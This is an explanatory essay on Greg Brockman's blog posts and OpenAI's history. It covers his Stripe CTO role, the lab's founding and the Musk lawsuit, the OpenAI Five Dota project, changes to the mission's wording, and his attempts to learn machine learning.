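# Greg Brockman's blog on OpenAI's founding, engineering culture and mission

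## The blog, the Stripe years and the founding of OpenAI (2010 to 2017)

Greg Brockman is a software engineer from North Dakota who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and is now its president. Before that he was chief technology officer (CTO) of Stripe, which handles online payments for other businesses. He has kept a personal blog since his Stripe years and has written there about his jobs, how programmers can move into artificial intelligence, and what OpenAI is for.

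It is a small blog. "I love to build. I sometimes also blog," Brockman wrote on his personal website, and between 2014 and 2026 he published about a dozen posts, two of them the texts of short speeches. Several years went by before the latest one. When it appeared, in August 2026, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) remarked that he hadn't realised Brockman had a blog. These are the posts that bear on OpenAI:

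- 2014: *#define CTO*, on the technology chief's job at Stripe
- 2015: *Leaving Stripe*
- 2016: *My path to OpenAI*
- 2017: *#define CTO OpenAI*, on the founding of the lab and his job there
- 2018: *OpenAI Five intro*, a speech before a match between people and OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2
- 2019: *The OpenAI Mission*, written with his co-founder Ilya Sutskever
- 2019: *OpenAI Five Finals Intro*, a second Dota speech
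- 2019: *How I became a machine learning practitioner*
- 2022: *It's time to become an ML engineer*
- 2026: *The Defender's Window*, on computer security

Two terms appear in nearly all of them. Machine learning means making software that gets its behaviour from data or practice instead of hand-written rules. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the work people do.

### Stripe and "#define CTO"

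Brockman came to programming through chemistry. He won a silver medal at the International Chemistry Olympiad and took a year off before college to write a chemistry textbook. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* (2026), he recalled a friend warning him that no publisher would take a textbook from someone without a doctorate, so he learned to build websites to put it online. He never finished the book. He went to Harvard, moved to MIT to be among better programmers, and dropped out in 2010 to join a startup then called /dev/payments, run by a small team that included the brothers Patrick and John Collison. It became Stripe, and by his own count he helped build it from 4 employees to 250.

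His favourite story from those years concerns the connection to the credit card networks. The job should have taken nine months, he told Stratechery, and the team did it in one sleepless 24-hour sprint, because missing the date by a day would have cost them another month. He told it again on the podcast Cheeky Pint to John Collison, who had stayed up with him. It is the sort of work he plainly liked best, and *#define CTO* is about how he lost it and tried to get it back. (The title is a programmer's joke: in the language C, "#define" is the instruction that gives a name its meaning.)

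In *#define CTO*, Brockman says he was doing the job of CTO well before he had the title. Stripe had hired him to write code, and he designed its server architecture and its vault for card numbers. But he also ran recruiting, wrote guides to the company's culture, helped new people settle in and made the first T-shirts. A colleague described this as being a full-time "early employee". When Stripe named him CTO, people were usually surprised that he wasn't CTO already.

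The arrangement broke down in the summer of 2013. Brockman had begun holding one-to-one meetings with every engineer on Tuesdays, and he needed most of the week to recover from them. He had to choose between technical work and managing people, and he wanted the technical work. A friend who was CTO elsewhere told him how much it had helped to hire a vice president of engineering, the executive who manages the engineers. Nobody inside Stripe wanted that job, because the company had hired people who, like him, preferred to build things.

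The hiring process was improvised, and the candidate, Marc Hedlund, told Brockman afterwards that "you folks have clearly never hired a manager before". Hedlund was one of a few outside managers whose advice had impressed Brockman, and when he became available, all 25 engineers met to discuss him. They knew only that the role would involve many one-to-ones, so they tested him with four days of back-to-back meetings, from ten until six, with everyone on the team, plus a talk to the whole company. Brockman also rang former colleagues whom Hedlund had not put forward as references, and asked Hedlund how the two of them would settle a disagreement. Hedlund answered that they would talk, and would hold off if either still had serious concerns.

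Brockman immediately handed over the one-to-ones and then, to his own surprise, recruiting. He realized that the role he had grown into over three years was almost entirely the ordinary job of a vice president of engineering. He struggled to let go of it even after handing it over, and engineers kept bringing him their problems. What helped most was taking his first vacation, in Hawaii, and then shutting himself away with a few colleagues to build a programming contest. He also admits that he had trouble telling "not the way I'd do it" from "bad".

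In the post, Brockman passes on advice about delegation. A leader can delegate a function completely, perhaps after setting some principles, and stay out of its execution. Or the leader can stay involved in every detail, which works for one area at most, as with Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook's product. The worst choice is what Brockman calls "sparse micromanagement", a term he had picked up from someone else, in which a leader steps into a random issue, overturns all the decisions and leaves again. His own remedy was more contact with Hedlund. They met for an hour every Monday and Friday, whether or not they had much to say, until Brockman could predict how Hedlund would react. One of them would also announce a plan and go ahead in 24 hours if nobody objected.

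Brockman then had to work out what a CTO does once somebody else manages the engineers, so he asked about 20 CTOs and vice presidents of engineering to describe their jobs. He expected most to be chief architects, who design the company's systems, but found only one. The rest saw themselves as facilitators who connected or mentored senior engineers, except for one who was in effect head of product. That last case led him to argue that it is harder to be a part-time chief architect than a part-time head of product, because a good product is simple enough to judge fairly quickly, while judging infrastructure requires building on it at length. He had been trying to act as chief architect while also being the "early employee", and he suspected that Stripe's systems were suffering because everyone assumed he was looking after them.

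He set up a working group on architecture to help other engineers with their designs, and then noticed that he no longer knew what was going on. All his evidence about the company dated from before Hedlund's arrival and was increasingly out of date. He could think of at most four ways to know the state of an organisation, and he was using none of them. One is to do the work. Another is to talk to a lot of people, which gives the general mood. A third is to observe the work, for instance by reading every change to the code; he had tried this for a month and found that most of the effort went into reconstructing what the author had been thinking. The last is to plan the work, though he doubted that planning could last without another source of information.

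So he went back to coding. Building a prototype alone and then handing it to another engineer had not worked. Building one jointly with an engineer from another team went a little better, but he had to fight for people's time. Joining a team and writing code with them seemed to work. When he wrote the post, he had been doing this for about a month, and he reported that he already understood the company better and supported his colleagues better.

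This argument is weaker than it looks. A month is not long, and by his own list, talking to many people would also have restored the lost information. He admits that he passed over that option because he knew which of the four options would make him happiest. He also wonders whether he is neglecting more valuable work, and answers with another CTO's maxim that one should manage one's energy, not one's time. The post is best read as an honest account of one person finding a job he could bear to do. Its general advice on delegation and on how executives lose touch holds up without the conclusion.

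### Turing's essay and the way out

The solution lasted less than a year at Stripe. *My path to OpenAI* begins well before the company, in the gap year when Brockman worked on the chemistry book. That year he read *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the 1950 essay in which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging a machine's intelligence by whether people could tell its conversation from a person's. Brockman was gripped by the idea of writing code that could understand something its author did not, and he started on a chatbot. It could talk about the weather very convincingly, but he couldn't make it really work, and as far as he could see nobody else had the techniques either, so he shelved it. At college he turned to programming languages instead, since a compiler or a program that checks other programs can "understand" code in a way its author cannot.

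Ten years later, he told Stratechery the story with a different emphasis. He focused on the second half of Turing's essay, where Turing gives up on writing down all the rules and suggests building a "child machine" that a teacher trains with rewards and punishments. That is close to reinforcement learning, or machine learning by trial and error, which OpenAI used heavily. In this version, he also asked his Harvard professors for AI research to do, saw the hand-built grammars of the day and decided that they were not what Turing had meant. He also remembered a chatbot success, a game that drew 1,500 visitors in one day. These details don't contradict the 2016 post, but they make the teenage Brockman's interests look somewhat closer to OpenAI's later work.

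Brockman was drawn back to AI partly by the people working in it. In 2013 and 2014, he said on Cheeky Pint, the programmers' news site Hacker News seemed to carry a new "deep learning for X" article every day. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks, which are layers of simple computing units whose connections adjust during training. In 2012 such a network beat hand-designed methods developed over decades at recognising images, and by 2014 the approach was doing well at translation. Brockman asked the one person he knew in the field for introductions, which kept leading him to the smartest of his college friends. He took that as a strong signal. By then he was also running a weekly reading group at Stripe on the long-term safety of AI.

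Brockman decided to leave Stripe in 2015. He told Stratechery that the company would succeed with or without him, and the next step up there was management, which he had already turned down in *#define CTO*. Patrick Collison sent him for advice to Sam Altman, who ran the startup investor Y Combinator, hoping that Altman would talk him into staying. Within three minutes, Altman concluded that Brockman had already made up his mind to leave and asked what he would do next. Brockman said he would do something in AI, which Altman was also thinking about.

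### The dinner

In *#define CTO OpenAI*, Brockman dates the lab's beginning to August 2015, when it was "just an idea" proposed at a dinner. He was there with Altman, Elon Musk (who ran Tesla and SpaceX), Ilya Sutskever (then a leading researcher at Google) and a handful of others. He writes that everyone came with their own ideas, but Musk and Altman had a "crisp vision" of a project to build safe AI for humanity's benefit. Brockman wanted to help however he could, and he and Altman began to gather a team.

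The vision was crisp because Altman and Musk had been working on it since spring. Musk's 2024 lawsuit against Altman, Brockman and OpenAI made much of the founders' correspondence public, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* presents it in order. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop AI regardless, that it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first, and that Y Combinator might start "a Manhattan Project for AI". On 24 June he proposed starting with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, with a governing group of five and pay that would not depend on what the researchers built. "Agree on all," Musk replied that night. Neither exchange was addressed to Brockman. He may well have experienced the dinner as the moment the idea took shape, but to Altman and Musk it must have seemed more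 like a recruiting event for a plan they already had.

In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About Building a Consumer Tech Company* (2025), Altman agreed that the dinner was explicitly about AI but said that it "gets mythologized". He said there were many dinners that year, many of them with Musk, and that people remember this one because so many of those involved were there. Brockman had given a similar account when the lab was days or weeks old. In Business Insider's *We talked to the tech chief of Elon Musk's new company* (December 2015), he traced OpenAI to "a bunch of conversations" among himself, Musk, Altman and others. The article also paraphrases him as saying that the idea began to turn into reality in January 2015, four months before Altman's first email to Musk. That date is inconsistent with the rest of the record, and the mistake could be Brockman's or the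 reporter's.

Testimony in court in spring 2026 added details about the dinner and another account of how OpenAI began. Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial live for The Verge, reported Brockman's testimony that the dinner took place in Menlo Park, that Musk arrived an hour late, and that Brockman got a lift home with Altman. Musk traced OpenAI to a quarrel with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had once called him a "specieist", someone who unfairly favours his own species (Fortune, 2026). These accounts can all be true, because each founder dates OpenAI's beginning from a conversation he took part in.

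### Recruiting the team

Brockman wrote in 2017 that the group lacked a technical visionary in AI. They wanted Sutskever, and who recruited him became a point of dispute at the trial. Musk claimed the central role, while Brockman testified, according to Local News Matters, that he had done the hard part. Brockman said that Sutskever kept agreeing to leave Google and then wavering, that the two talked several times, and that Sutskever said yes by text message after Brockman pressed him once more shortly before the announcement was due.

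Emails show that on 20 November 2015 Altman was already planning to put Sutskever on the board with himself and Musk. Yet on the morning of the launch, 11 December, Musk still had to ask whether Sutskever had given "a solid yes", and offered to phone anyone who was unsure. Altman replied at 12:15 that Sutskever had "just" given his word, and the news was due out at 1:30. This fits Brockman's last-minute text very well, though Altman didn't say who had received the promise, and Musk's money and name surely mattered to every recruit. Sutskever had mixed feelings about the money. In texts to Brockman that Lopatto and Lawler quote, he worried that Musk's presence could make the work stressful and that, since Musk would be paying, it would be hard to stop.

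Brockman had reasons to give an account that favored him. He was a defendant, and Newsday (2026) reported that he disclosed a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims after an advisory jury sided with OpenAI, but that outcome doesn't establish who persuaded Sutskever. The emails are better evidence than anyone's testimony, although the parties to the lawsuit chose which ones to present.

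They are very good evidence of Brockman's own part in the founding. On 22 November he sent Musk a draft of the launch announcement and the template for offer letters, which offered a salary of $175,000 plus 0.25% of each group of startups that Y Combinator funded while the recruit was there. He wanted the announcement to appeal above all to researchers and to present OpenAI as a neutral new group that would collaborate widely. Musk preferred to win over the general public, with a longer version for recruits behind a link, and told him to announce $1 billion in funding because $100 million would sound hopeless next to Google. Then on 8 December Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the release was to attract talent, and "Not sure Greg totally gets that." This was unfair, because Brockman had argued for addressing researchers sixteen days earlier.

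Other labs competed fiercely for those researchers. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind, Google's AI lab in London, was about to make the whole team large counteroffers. Brockman told Musk in February 2016 that OpenAI had raised every founding member's salary by $100,000 the day after the announcement and asked each for a personal promise to ignore rival bids. One founding researcher, Wojciech Zaremba, passed up a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. Brockman did not yet feel comfortable setting pay by himself and asked Musk for guidance, and Musk told him to raise it.

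### Was there a plan?

OpenAI's founders publicly described the lab as a place for patient science. Brockman told Business Insider that breakthroughs depended on serendipity and "You can't rush it". His model was Xerox PARC, the research centre that developed much of the personal computer, including the mouse and the graphical interface. He cited PARC again the following April in *OpenAI Cofounder Greg Brockman Is Building The Xerox PARC Of AI* (High, 2016), which lists PARC's Alan Kay among his influences. As a nonprofit, OpenAI had no investors to hurry it, but in February 2016 Musk wanted a significant result within six to nine months.

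Ten years later, Brockman remembered more of a plan. According to the episode page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, he explained on the podcast in April 2026 how an early retreat in Napa "produced the three-step technical plan OpenAI has followed for a decade". The wording is the podcast's, and the same claim appears in the listing for The Knowledge Project's *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026). A year earlier, Altman had told Stratechery nearly the opposite, recalling a research lab with "no even sketch of an idea" that was lost in the wilderness and solved each problem as it came up.

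The conflict is partly resolved by the fact that Altman was talking mostly about products, revenue and structure. A lab can know which scientific problems it wants to work on without knowing what it will sell. Brockman agreed on Cheeky Pint that OpenAI did "everything in reverse", pursuing a technology with no idea how anyone would apply it. But the founders had technical ideas from the start. Brockman told Stratechery that in November 2015 they already imagined training an AI on screen pixels, keyboard and mouse, so that it could do any task a person does at a computer.

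But the people who wrote the Napa plan did not yet know which part of it would matter most, so "followed for a decade" is too neat. In February 2016, when Musk demanded speed, Sutskever replied that they could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. In the exchange, which OpenAI has published, he wrote that ideas come from top people and that large clusters of computers, though well worth having, "play a less important role". OpenAI made its name by discovering that more computing power kept yielding better systems. Brockman says the lab stumbled on this later, during the Dota project, and had not set out to prove it.

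### The job he found

*#define CTO OpenAI* is a sequel, as its title suggests. Brockman opens it by saying that he has finally found the role he was looking for in 2014, one in which he can have a large effect by writing code, and that he found it by not looking. He chose a problem that mattered more to him than his own role, brought the right people together, and discovered that writing code was the best way to make them effective.

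In the lab's first months, Brockman was again the "early employee." According to the trial report *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, OpenAI at first operated out of his apartment in San Francisco's Mission District. He sent the offer letters, described the health insurance, worried about interns' pay and took questions from Wired's fact-checkers. He had been relieved to pass this kind of work to Hedlund, but at OpenAI, as at Stripe, it came before the coding. The projects he lists include Gym, a toolkit that OpenAI released in 2016 for testing reinforcement learning.

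Brockman told Stratechery that this time he stayed in touch with code for almost another decade after the 2014 post. He has since learned to move a team forward without being "hands on keyboard" himself, which he found difficult but now says he loves even more.

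## How Brockman explained OpenAI's mission and AGI (2018 to 2019)

Much of the code Brockman wrote at OpenAI went into a program that played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Each player picks one hero from more than a hundred and sees only part of the map. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman, Chan and colleagues, 2019) lists Brockman among the developers of an early version that played one against one, and of its successor, OpenAI Five, which played the team game. He introduced OpenAI Five to live audiences in August 2018 and April 2019 and posted both speeches on his blog.

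### A game as preparation for AGI

OpenAI Five was a set of five neural networks, each controlling one hero. Its programmers gave it no strategy. It started with random actions, was rewarded or punished for the results, and gradually did more of what led to rewards. It practised against itself, so its opponent improved as fast as it did. In *OpenAI Five intro*, Brockman told the first audience that it played 180 years of games a day and that its networks were about the size of an ant's brain.

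That day the system beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes. OpenAI (2018) reported that it then won two of three games against players in the top 0.05%, four of whom had played professionally. It lost the third after the audience deliberately gave it a bad set of heroes; before that game began, it estimated its chance of winning at 2.9%. Later that month it lost both its matches at The International, the Dota world championship, as The Outline reported. OpenAI trained it for several more months, and in April 2019 it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. OpenAI (2019) attributed the improvement to eight times as much training computation. Members of the public then had four days to look for weaknesses, and the system won 99.4% of its games against them.

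Brockman gave two reasons for treating the game Dota as preparation for AGI: it requires teamwork, quick strategy and decisions based on partial information, and OpenAI's method for learning it was general. He explained in *OpenAI Five Finals Intro* that OpenAI had written code for learning but none for playing, and that "our learning code doesn't know it's meant for Dota". OpenAI had used the same technology to control a robotic hand, and he expected similar technology to be used in creative assistants and in robots that care for the elderly.

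The learning code was general in this sense, but the player it produced was very narrow. The networks that beat OG could not control the robotic hand, which needed its own training. They did not play all of Dota either. The match used only 17 heroes because the system had been too slow to master a larger set of 25. Brockman did not mention this limit in his speech. By the time of the match, the system had played about 45,000 years of Dota. OpenAI conceded that so much practice can be impractical outside a game or a simulation, though it pointed out that the robotic hand had learned entirely in simulation. Caring for an elderly person seems much harder to simulate than the hand's task of turning a block.

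The project's more important lesson for OpenAI was about scale. The team had expected to need cleverer algorithms but found that it mostly needed a much larger training run. Brockman touched on this in the first speech, when he said that the computing power available for AI had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. The idea was already central inside OpenAI. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that in as little as four years an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He wrote that finding the algorithm would take another two to four years of experiments in a "competitive multiagent simulation", a category that includes Dota. In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that this was a "credible path" which Dota and DeepMind's Go program had validated.

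So when Brockman told a crowd of gamers that the day's match would "have implications for the world", he meant it fairly literally. He was wrong about the path, at least in the form he had described to Musk. The systems that later made OpenAI famous learned mostly by predicting text, although the lesson about scale also applied to them.

### "The OpenAI Mission"

In March 2019, a month before the match against OG, Brockman and Sutskever explained on the blog the purpose of OpenAI's work. They did so when OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that could take money from investors.

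In *The OpenAI Mission*, Brockman and Sutskever define AGI as "automated systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition depends on results, not on whether a machine really understands anything, so in principle an economist could check it. But they don't say whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages, or whether the machine has to be cheaper than the person, and it could take many years to get from meeting the easiest of those readings to meeting the hardest. A few lines later they describe AGI differently, as the "machine that thinks" that the founders of the field hoped to build in the 1950s, but a system might do most paid work and still fall well short of that.

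Brockman and Sutskever argue for taking AGI seriously because AI had stalled several times over 60 years, but since 2012 deep learning had made steady progress in many areas with the same few simple tools. Seven years of progress don't guarantee more, and they claim only that it is "reasonable to start taking AGI seriously", adding that nobody knows how far off it is. They had been much bolder in private. Sutskever had made his 2017 forecast, and Brockman had told Musk that the two of them could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years. The closest they come to giving a date on the blog is Sutskever's remark that AGI might arrive on a timescale relevant to his lifetime.

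Brockman and Sutskever imagine a network of computerised doctors to show what AGI could do. It would pool more clinical experience than any person could have, diagnose very well, understand how a treatment works in many different conditions, and make fewer mistakes. It would also cost very little and be open to everyone. The medical claims are a forecast about technology, but cost and access depend on who owns the network and what they charge. OpenAI's mission is supposed to solve that problem, and in this example Brockman and Sutskever simply assume it is solved.

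They explain the danger by comparing AGI to a "hyper-effective company". A company, they write, already surpasses the abilities of any one person. With good goals it can improve many lives, but without proper checks it may cut down rainforests or sell cigarettes to children. The comparison helps readers who find talk of dangerous machines far-fetched, because nobody thinks a tobacco company needs to be conscious or malicious to do harm. But a company consists of people, who can refuse an order or go to the press, and courts can fine it or break it up. None of those checks would automatically apply to an AGI, so the comparison probably makes the problem look more manageable than it is.

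They name three risks:

- the AGI pursues goals that its operator specified wrongly
- malicious people subvert an AGI that is already in use
- the economy grows out of control without improving human lives

In the post, Brockman and Sutskever don't mention the concentration of power or a race to AGI, though both risks bear on the decision they were announcing, to bring in investors and grow faster. The concentration of power had worried them greatly. In September 2017 they had told Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship" and that his terms for a new company could make him the dictator. OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, also warned against uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", and against a late-stage race to AGI that left no time for precautions.

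Finally, they argue that the world should deal with AGI's safety and policy risks "before it is created", because powerful systems are hard to change once people depend on them. They give the example of the Internet, where engineers have found it difficult to add security afterwards.

### How the mission's wording changed

OpenAI has stated its mission in several ways:

- December 2015, in the launch announcement that Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, reprinted: to develop "digital intelligence" for the good of all humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"
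- about 2017, on OpenAI's mission page: to "build safe AGI" and ensure that its benefits are "as widely and evenly distributed as possible"
- April 2018, in OpenAI's Charter: to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity"
- March 2019, in *The OpenAI Mission*: the same, except that AGI now means "automated systems" where the Charter had "highly autonomous systems"
- June 2026, from Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*: the same aim again

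In 2015 OpenAI treated human-level AI as a distant possibility that a responsible lab should be ready for. By 2017 OpenAI intended to build it. The Charter then loosened the goal from building AGI to ensuring that it turns out well, and OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped someone else achieve that. OpenAI also promised in the Charter to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. Brockman and Sutskever left that promise out of their post. Altman and Pachocki don't repeat it either, but they call for an international organisation that could slow down AI development when necessary.

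The word "evenly" also disappeared. Both the launch announcement and the 2017 page had used it. "Benefits all of humanity" is a weaker standard, because everyone can gain something from a technology while a few people collect most of the proceeds.

OpenAI's 2017 page omitted the phrase about financial return but still described OpenAI as a nonprofit whose staff would pursue the mission regardless of "opportunities for selfish gain". The 2018 Charter contained neither the phrase nor this description. In it, OpenAI expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. By then the founders had been discussing a for-profit company for nine months. Nothing in the official mission ruled out OpenAI LP when it appeared in March 2019.

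Altman and Pachocki keep the 2018 wording but imagine AGI differently. They want to give "everyone on Earth a personal AGI", which makes AGI sound more like a product than an event. They also write that "entirely automating everything" would be unfulfilling and dangerous. That does not strictly contradict defining AGI as machines that outperform people at most paid work, but it leaves open what work people would still be paid to do.

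### Capital, control and the diary

Brockman and Sutskever said OpenAI created OpenAI LP mainly to raise more capital. OpenAI capped what investors could earn from the company and kept it under the nonprofit's control.

OpenAI did need far more money, and this was on record well before 2019. In July 2017 Sutskever wanted to go from 600 of the specialised chips used for training to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought the hardware for AGI would eventually cost under $10 billion. Donations were far smaller. OpenAI (2024) put the nonprofit's total at less than $45 million from Musk and a little over $90 million from everyone else, against the $1 billion announced at its launch. Musk agreed about the scale of the problem, writing in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

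Musk had also agreed that the remedy was a for-profit. After meeting him on 13 July 2017, Brockman noted Musk's view that a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Brockman proposed a for-profit from 2018. In September Musk had a public benefit corporation, or "B-corp" (a for-profit with a stated public mission), registered for the purpose. He wanted a majority of the shares, initial control and the job of chief executive. Brockman and Sutskever refused, and Musk stopped funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

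Brockman kept a private diary during this period, and Musk's lawyers obtained it for the lawsuit. In the entry that drew the most attention, he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Fortune (2026) dates it to September 2017 and Local News Matters to August. He also wrote that accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On 6 November, after breakfast with Sutskever, he concluded that "we truly want the b-corp". Another entry from that day reads, "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

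In Musk's view, Brockman and Altman let him believe in the nonprofit while they looked for a way out of it, and at least one of them did this to get rich. His lawyer, Steven Molo, compared the result to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*.

OpenAI replied by publishing longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026). OpenAI says that Musk was then demanding a commitment to the nonprofit and two more board seats, and that Brockman and Sutskever thought it would be deceptive to agree and later create a for-profit without his approval. This account fits the diary, where Brockman wrote "don't wanna say that we're committed" just before the sentence about the lie. Together the two sentences give a reason not to make a promise he might break, and OpenAI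 says he and Sutskever never made it.

The longer extracts don't always help Brockman. Musk's filing quoted his prediction that Musk would "correctly" say "we weren't honest with him in the end" about still wanting a for-profit. In the diary the sentence continues, "just without him", which makes it worse. Brockman also wrote that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him. Sixteen months later OpenAI set up a for-profit without Musk, but it was a new company under the nonprofit, and Musk had already left. He saw the announcement in advance and asked only that OpenAI make clear he had no financial interest in the for-profit.

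An email Brockman sent Musk on 31 January 2018 is harder to reconcile with the diary. Twelve weeks after concluding that he truly wanted the B-corp, Brockman wrote that OpenAI's "biggest tool is the moral high ground" and that they must "try our best to remain a non-profit" to keep it. But he also told Musk in the same email that investors were much keener than donors and that Altman was working on a new way to raise money, so Musk had reason to suspect that OpenAI might move toward a for-profit structure.

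The capital explanation is therefore true but incomplete. OpenAI could hardly have bought the computers it wanted with donations, but Brockman also wanted to be rich. He and Sutskever more or less admitted this to Musk in the September email that ended the negotiations, writing that they had let "the idea of financial return" drive their decisions. Shares were also useful for recruiting, since by Brockman's account OpenAI lost people almost only over pay. *The OpenAI Mission* mentions none of this.

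The spring 2026 trial in Oakland didn't settle whether anyone had betrayed the charity, because the jurors never reached that question. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the nine advisory jurors took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OpenAI had argued that he had three years to claim breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *The judge & jury never actually ruled on the merits* explains. The judge said "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been prepared to dismiss the case on the spot, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134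 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported.

### Safety in advance and iterative deployment

In TIME's profile *Greg Brockman* (2023), Brockman called iterative deployment "the most important decision we've made in OpenAI's history". Under this policy, OpenAI releases each stronger system as it becomes ready, watches what goes wrong and fixes it before releasing the next one. This sounds like the opposite of his argument four years earlier that the world should deal with AGI's risks before anyone creates it. He asked the interviewer to imagine building an AGI without ever having deployed anything before: "Are you gonna get that right?"

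The two positions are compatible if the early releases count as part of the preparation. In 2019 Brockman and Sutskever wanted the safety work done before AGI, but they didn't say it all had to happen in a laboratory. A lab that has dealt with millions of users, including some who try to misuse its systems, ought to be better prepared for AGI than one that has only run its own tests.

That works only if weaker systems fail in ways similar to stronger ones. This seems likely for misuse, since people who want to commit fraud or break into computers will try it with whatever systems they can get. It is much less certain for the first risk on the 2019 list, a system with wrongly specified goals. A system may behave well because it is too weak to do much damage, and OpenAI could then learn little about its successor from its good record. It also helps to know which release is the last one before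 AGI, and "most economically valuable work" is too loose a definition to identify it.

The Internet is an awkward example for Brockman here. Its engineers released it in stages and learned from its use for decades, yet security was still hard to add. If the comparison holds, gradual release would leave the world with powerful AI systems that nobody can easily change. Brockman's best answer would be that OpenAI runs its main models on its own computers and can replace or withdraw one quickly, which nobody could do with the Internet. But withdrawing or replacing a model gets harder once hospitals and businesses depend on it, and harder still for a company whose investors are counting on the revenue.

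## Engineers and researchers at OpenAI (2019 to 2022)

In *How I became a machine learning practitioner* (July 2019), Brockman admitted that for OpenAI's first three years he had dreamed of becoming a machine learning expert but made little progress. When he introduced OpenAI Five to its first audience in August 2018, he still did not believe he could do the machine learning behind it.

OpenAI's founders wanted to build working systems that did previously impossible tasks. This takes both research and engineering, so they made it a principle to value the two equally. In 2019, by Brockman's count, 25% of the team mainly used software skills, 25% mainly used machine learning skills and the other half mixed them. Brockman always had software to write, first for Gym, then for Universe and then for Dota, and he kept putting off studying machine learning.

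The percentages cover only what work people did, not who chose the projects or who earned more. Brockman's own story suggests that being a pure engineer at OpenAI could be frustrating even for a founder.

### Getting inside Dota

To learn a game by trial and error, a program needs a description of the game at each moment, a way to send back an action, and a score for the result. Brockman had to build this interface for Dota without access to the game's source code.

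Dota runs scripts written in the programming language Lua inside a "sandbox" that limits what they can access. Brockman found a way out of the sandbox. He also put a small server inside the game, using a Linux feature that loads extra code into a program as it starts, so that other software could control the game. He exported the game's whole state in a compact format and wrote a Python library on top, designed to let researchers later change how many players were learning at once.

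Brockman loved this work, and his teammates cheered whenever he got past an obstacle. But he felt "half blind" on Dota because he could look at a problem only as software, whereas at Stripe he had known the product's code well enough to change any part of it. He sometimes struggled with a hard problem that a slightly different approach to the machine learning would have avoided.

Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, who led the machine learning, could do both. The common wisdom at OpenAI was that reinforcement learning algorithms didn't scale: they would stop improving as the team added computers. Pachocki and Sidor doubted it. They wrote Rapid, a framework that spreads reinforcement learning over many machines, and kept scaling it up. On Cheeky Pint, Brockman recalled that they started with 16 processor cores on a desktop computer and then went to 32. He said it felt as if they doubled the scale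 every week, and the performance doubled with it.

Brockman's figures are impressions. In 2019 he put the interval at about two weeks, and he never says what "performance" measured. But the team "never hit a wall", which is the best evidence he offers for the principle that engineering and research count equally. It was a scientific finding that reinforcement learning scales, and nobody could have made it without the software to test it.

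Dota also taught him about managing research. He started the project with a list of dates by which the system would beat particular players, and it missed the first one. He concluded that a team can't promise results of that kind, only the work it will do, such as running certain experiments or adding a feature by a given day.

His example was the one-against-one bot at The International in 2017. On the first day, the bot lost a game to a professional who used an item that wasn't in its training. The team stayed up until four in the morning to add the item and restart the training. The semi-professional who tested the new bot thought it looked broken because it kept taking damage for no apparent reason, but it had learned to bait him, and he lost when he moved in to kill it. The new bot played the opening badly, so the team combined it with the older one, and the combined bot beat the world's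 top player.

Brockman told this as a story about how deep learning works, and the baiting is a good example of a strategy nobody designed. But the last step was ordinary engineering. People noticed that each bot was good at a different part of the game and joined the bots by hand.

### A failed attempt at imitation

In July 2017 the Dota software was stable enough for Brockman to try a machine learning project of his own. He chose behavioural cloning, which trains a network on recordings of human players to predict what a person would do in each situation. But the network's small mistakes lead it into situations that the recorded players never encountered, where it has nothing to copy.

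Brockman hardly got far enough to find out whether he had this problem. He couldn't always tell which version of the code had produced a result. When he needed to compare a run with one from the week before, he would find that he hadn't saved the earlier one properly. He kept discovering small bugs that had been corrupting his results. When colleagues kindly told him that behavioural cloning was hard, he corrected them, saying that he was a newbie and that the failure "probably said more about my abilities than the problem".

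Brockman had one brief success when his colleague Jie Tang used his code as the starting point for teaching the bot to block creeps, which means slowing down its own side's computer-controlled soldiers by standing in their way. Tang then improved the result with reinforcement learning. But he soon found that he did better without Brockman's code, and Brockman never tried machine learning on the Dota project again.

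### The chatbot

Brockman's next chance came after OpenAI Five lost at The International in 2018. The system mostly needed more training, which left him with less to do, and in November he decided to gamble three months on studying. He learns best by building something, so he chose to build a chatbot, the project he had shelved before college.

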